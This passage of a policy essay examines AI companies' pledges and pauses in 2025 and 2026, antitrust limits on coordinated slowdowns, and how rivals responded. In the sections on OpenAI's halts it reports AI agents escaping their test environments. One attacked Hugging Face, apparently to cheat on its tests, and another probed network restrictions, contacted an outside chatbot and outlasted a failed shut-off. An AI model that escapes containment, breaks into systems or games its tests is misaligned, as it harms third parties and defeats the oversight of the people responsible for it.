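*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model of a race where the winner takes almost the whole prize, the size of the catastrophe deters no one, because every player bears the same loss whoever causes it. This resembles the replacement argument, in which the risk from everyone else's work cancels out of the comparison. The result holds only if one player's restraint leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses may still win and would then build the system safely, so the size of the catastrophe matters in their model.

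### Antitrust law

These models suggest that firms should agree to slow down, but such an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts might treat a joint pause as illegal per se, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

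Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

A firm that pauses alone faces much less legal risk, because the offence requires an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each version, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself under public pressure, but considerable risk if they sign a contract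 with one another. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Obeying a law that requires everyone to pause is not an offence.

Inspections, notices and penalties for cheating make a conditional commitment reliable, but they also make it legally dangerous because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can also sue. Nine days after the four laboratories endorsed a slower pace, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

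Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports the view of David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own legal problem by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. He is probably right about sharing test results or accident reports, but it is much less certain that they could agree to limit the pace of development without one.

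There are several proposed remedies:

- *Official guidance.* The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which kinds of cooperation they would accept. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Neither would stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could change its mind.
- *A wider research law.* The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses that outsiders can review.
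- *An exemption for sharing information.* A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. A similar law for AI would help them warn one another, though it would not clearly cover a pause.
- *A legal duty to pause.* Congress could require every developer to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold, so no agreement between companies would be necessary.

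AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance.

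Suspicion of agreements between competitors has some basis, because they can also agree to be less careful. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust better than the law required. A broad antitrust exemption could protect such agreements as well as a useful pause, so a legal duty to pause seems the better remedy if Congress can pass one.

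Until then, antitrust law makes it risky for firms to slow down by agreement, but it leaves each firm free to slow down alone, let outside evaluators inspect its models, and ask Congress for a rule that would bind its rivals.

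## AI companies' pledges and pauses, 2023 to 2026

A company that slows down on its own runs little legal risk. In 2023, Anthropic promised to slow down if its safeguards fell short. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 but still delayed a training run that November. OpenAI halted training twice between July and September 2026. These episodes are the best evidence so far of what an AI company loses by holding back and how its rivals react.

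### Pledges with exceptions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards the company would need at each. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The company described the policy, in a passage quoted by GovAI, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate precautions.

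A footnote to the pledge made an exception, at first only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where Anthropic's own AI could help in the defence. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. In that case, Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate.

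OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This exception was narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applied only after a rival had released such a system.

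These exceptions are reasonable if a company's restraint is useless once another company has gone ahead, as in the assurance game. But if five companies all have such an exception, the least careful one can release the other four from their promises. If that company's lapse creates only part of the total danger, the other four would add to it by going ahead too, even though their restraint would still have been useful.

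### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Besides the replacement argument, Anthropic had another reason for dropping the pledge in February 2026. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. GovAI thinks Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and pause, keep the pledge and use the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. GovAI prefers the third, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

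Anthropic's written policy made its precautions depend on its competitors both before and after the change, but from different starting points. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and tightens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is most of the time, because uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the strict ones.

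Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments about competitors. Two of them, described earlier, are promises to delay, one if Anthropic is clearly ahead and the other if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk. The third applies if a single competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy with the same effort or less. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

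Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company had revised four more times by July 8, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, or seems about to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The July revision clarified that the second condition is not met if AI does much of the research but overall progress is no faster because other sources of progress are declining.

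In November, Anthropic came close to this line. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI, METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The policy's measure is slightly different, since it covers overall capabilities and compares their progress with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. Even if Anthropic had crossed the line, probably neither promise would have applied, because its competitors were only a few months behind and their precautions were largely hidden.

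GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still think the company could have promised more regardless of what its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability.

### An offer in June and a petition in July

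In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the leading AI developers and governments slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work, as Quartz reported. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, made the proposal in *When AI builds itself*, a post about AI systems that could build their own successors. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too.

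Anthropic's commitment had demanding conditions. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, it required well-resourced laboratories in several countries to suspend work at the same time, with effective verification, which would mean that both the United States and China had to take part. The analysis also describes the offer as part of Anthropic's long effort to build a reputation for safety. Such mechanisms are hard to set up, and Scientific American notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind AI models makes a slowdown difficult to monitor or enforce. The software blog Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

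Anthropic's offer to stop if other companies meet its terms can still be useful. Other companies can see what those terms are, and Anthropic would be embarrassed to refuse if they ever met them. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, and it restrained nobody in the meantime.

In July, employees of AI companies issued their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier". AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed it, and describes it as a petition for the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a more cautious request, to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. Employees can't verify what a rival laboratory is doing either, but they know their own company's work, and the companies compete hard to hire them. Their support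 makes it harder for executives to say that only outsiders want to slow down.

### OpenAI's summer halt

In mid-July, an AI agent running on two of OpenAI's models left the environment in which OpenAI was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, the agent coordinated the attack with other agents, apparently to cheat on its tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

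OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both the attack and early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before it could continue developing such a model.

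Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, as were many experiments that needed more secure computers. New monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Over a year, that could easily cost more than a two-week pause. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's safety lead, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

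By September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and so many people were using it that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company can stop training its next system while it prepares to sell one it has already trained. A halt in training therefore delays future capabilities but may do little to slow the product releases that put pressure on competitors.

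OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It may well have needed to, since the old rules were not written for agents that coordinate an attack. But a company's promise is weaker if it can rewrite the rule that stopped it without anyone else's permission.

Competitors showed little sign of slowing down in response. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI also had good reasons to halt regardless of what others did, because its own agents had escaped its control and exposed it to lawsuits and theft. A rival without the same problem had less to gain by stopping.

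### September: an essay, another halt and an accord

On September 11, Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. The next day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He asked every leading company to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

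Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others.

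OpenAI promised the same day to match the offer of embedded evaluators. This is the clearest case in this record of a company's voluntary step leading a rival to promise the same. Letting evaluators in takes staff time and risks embarrassment, but it doesn't drive customers to competitors, which helps explain why OpenAI followed. Embedded evaluators also make later restraint easier to trust, because they can see whether a training run has stopped.

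Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training, and Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

OpenAI's second halt followed a smaller incident. On September 20, during a training exercise that was supposed to be offline, an agent that could not find some information began probing its network restrictions. It reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic shut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any work in which they used tools. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further.

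OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared. This pause was broader than the one in the summer. OpenAI later said that it had done real harm to the company's competitive position, but gave no figure.

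The federal government gave little help with Amodei's second step. Amodei points out that the White House accord that month recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. So the companies could expect encouragement to be more open, but no assurance that anyone would make their competitors slow down.

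### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, eleven days after it went public. It had moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to protect the model from theft and better align its behaviour with human intentions. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was not responding to an incident. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

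If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. The loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the time. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Moving those people may slow the company more than the delay itself. Amodei says the extra effort helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

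Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Keeping a model from the public protects people from misuse, but if the main worry is that AI will speed up AI development, the greater danger comes from the company's own use of the model. To address that danger, Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. It also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt.

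Amodei calls Anthropic's 14-day wait an experiment and says the company may extend it. He would like Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the rule. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. After the November essay, he corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

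Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. The rule would delay this by less than six times 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If each new model lets them work twice as fast as the last, 14 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 7 days with the new one, so each wait delays them by only 7 days.

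| Waiting period | Time lost per generation | Time lost over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 270 days |

Six weeks in all is very little time to learn how to control a new kind of system. The wait is also meant to let people study each model before it helps build the next. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious fault, but probably not a subtle one, particularly if the model can detect when people are testing it.

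### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, and loosening the limits as safety methods improved. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

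OpenAI also explained why it wanted shared standards. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and gave its September halt as an example. That sounds like a company in an assurance game, but its willingness to accept inspection of its own work would be a better test than its statements.

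OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify that laboratories respected it, and what would happen if one did not, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wants the law to set the limits, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a model.

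### What outsiders could check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the November delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and would not see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to proceed and whether it has followed the 14-day rule. That rule exempts safety research but not capability research, and the line between them is often unclear. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building the next one.

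Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, gives some independent reason to believe in the delay. It disclosed that the company had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the delay was not news to investors on November 30, because the prospectus had already listed it as a risk to the business.

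Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and within weeks METR published the unwelcome finding that the company was speeding up. Evaluators able to publish such a finding could also confirm when a training run started and which models the researchers were using. They would still depend on Anthropic for access, and they could tell Anthropic whether its competitors were doing the same only if those competitors let them in too.

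### Did competitors follow?

| Step | What it cost | Who could check it | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Little until safeguards fell short | Mainly Anthropic | Eleven companies adopted similar frameworks |
| Anthropic's June 2026 offer | Nothing yet | Nobody, until a mechanism exists | No joint pause followed |
| OpenAI's summer halt | Two weeks of some training, a postponed large run, more computing | OpenAI | Meta accelerated, according to PYMNTS |
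| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Staff time and some privacy | METR | OpenAI promised to match them |
| OpenAI's September halt | A "real" cost, with no figure | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google released new models |
| White House accord | Little to sign | Outside auditors, without legal force | Several large companies signed |
| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks of pretraining | Mainly Anthropic, with some support from its prospectus | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

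Companies have copied one another's documents and welcomed one another's evaluators, but they have not delayed when others did. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The last row is the least certain because Anthropic made its announcement only a few days ago, and competitors who wanted to respond would need longer to change their plans.

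This fits the experiments on leadership described earlier, in which followers responded a little but not enough to make up for the leader's loss. But it also counts against the claim that no AI company can slow down first and stay competitive. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice within three months while its competitors carried on, and it was still among the leaders afterwards. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei said the delay probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. It then completed the largest share sale on record. Companies of this size can clearly survive a pause of a few weeks, but nobody has tested a pause of a year.

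### Self-interest

Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's restraint is mostly marketing. The delayed training run was one customers couldn't see, while the models that brought in revenue came out on time, two of them ten days before the company went public. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but that doesn't settle the question, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

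Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, also worries that leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. He adds that Amodei has said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

These critics are right that Anthropic benefits from looking responsible. The motive matters less than it may seem, because a delay made for publicity gives security engineers as much time as one made out of conscience. But a company that holds back because restraint is popular will probably stop when restraint becomes unpopular or expensive, which is a good reason to want a law. Amodei's proposal that a federal law should mostly be a minimum, with states free to go further, also counts against the suspicion that he only wants convenient rules. A company that wanted a light burden would be expected to ask for a single national rule that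 overrode stricter state laws.

Whether Anthropic has done too little depends on how great the danger is. If Amodei is right to warn that a group of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year of September 2026, a six-week delay and a 14-day wait are hard to defend as proportionate. He answers that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, and that only a law can make everyone comply. This explains why Anthropic can't solve the problem alone, but not why it can manage a wait of only 14 days while asking Congress to impose 60.

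### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Under Anthropic's June offer, a pause would follow an agreement. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, has argued that one side should pause first and then negotiate.

A company has good reason to consider pausing during talks, because if development continues, the systems under discussion may be much more dangerous by the end. A pause also makes a warning more believable, especially if the company publishes the test results that alarmed it and shows that it tried and failed to fix the problem. Hoel found that early emissions cuts have a weakness, which is that others can take them for granted. Rivals could not simply do that with a pause, because the company could resume development.

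A company that stops alone gains little time, because it can delay the most advanced systems by no more than its lead, usually a few months. The biologists at Asilomar needed seven months just to hold their meeting, and the nuclear powers needed almost five years to agree on a treaty.

Stopping first and negotiating afterwards makes more sense for a country than for a company. If all the American companies stopped together, the United States would have perhaps 6 to 12 months to negotiate before Chinese companies caught up, compared with the few weeks or months that any one company could gain by stopping alone. Only the government could reliably arrange a joint stop, and Trump has said he will not.

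A company could limit its losses from pausing alone by stopping for three months at first. It could let evaluators confirm the pause and publish in advance its conditions for extending it, such as which competitors would have to join. If none joined, it would resume after losing three months. Anthropic held Mythos back for longer than that, but it was delaying a release and could keep training other models.
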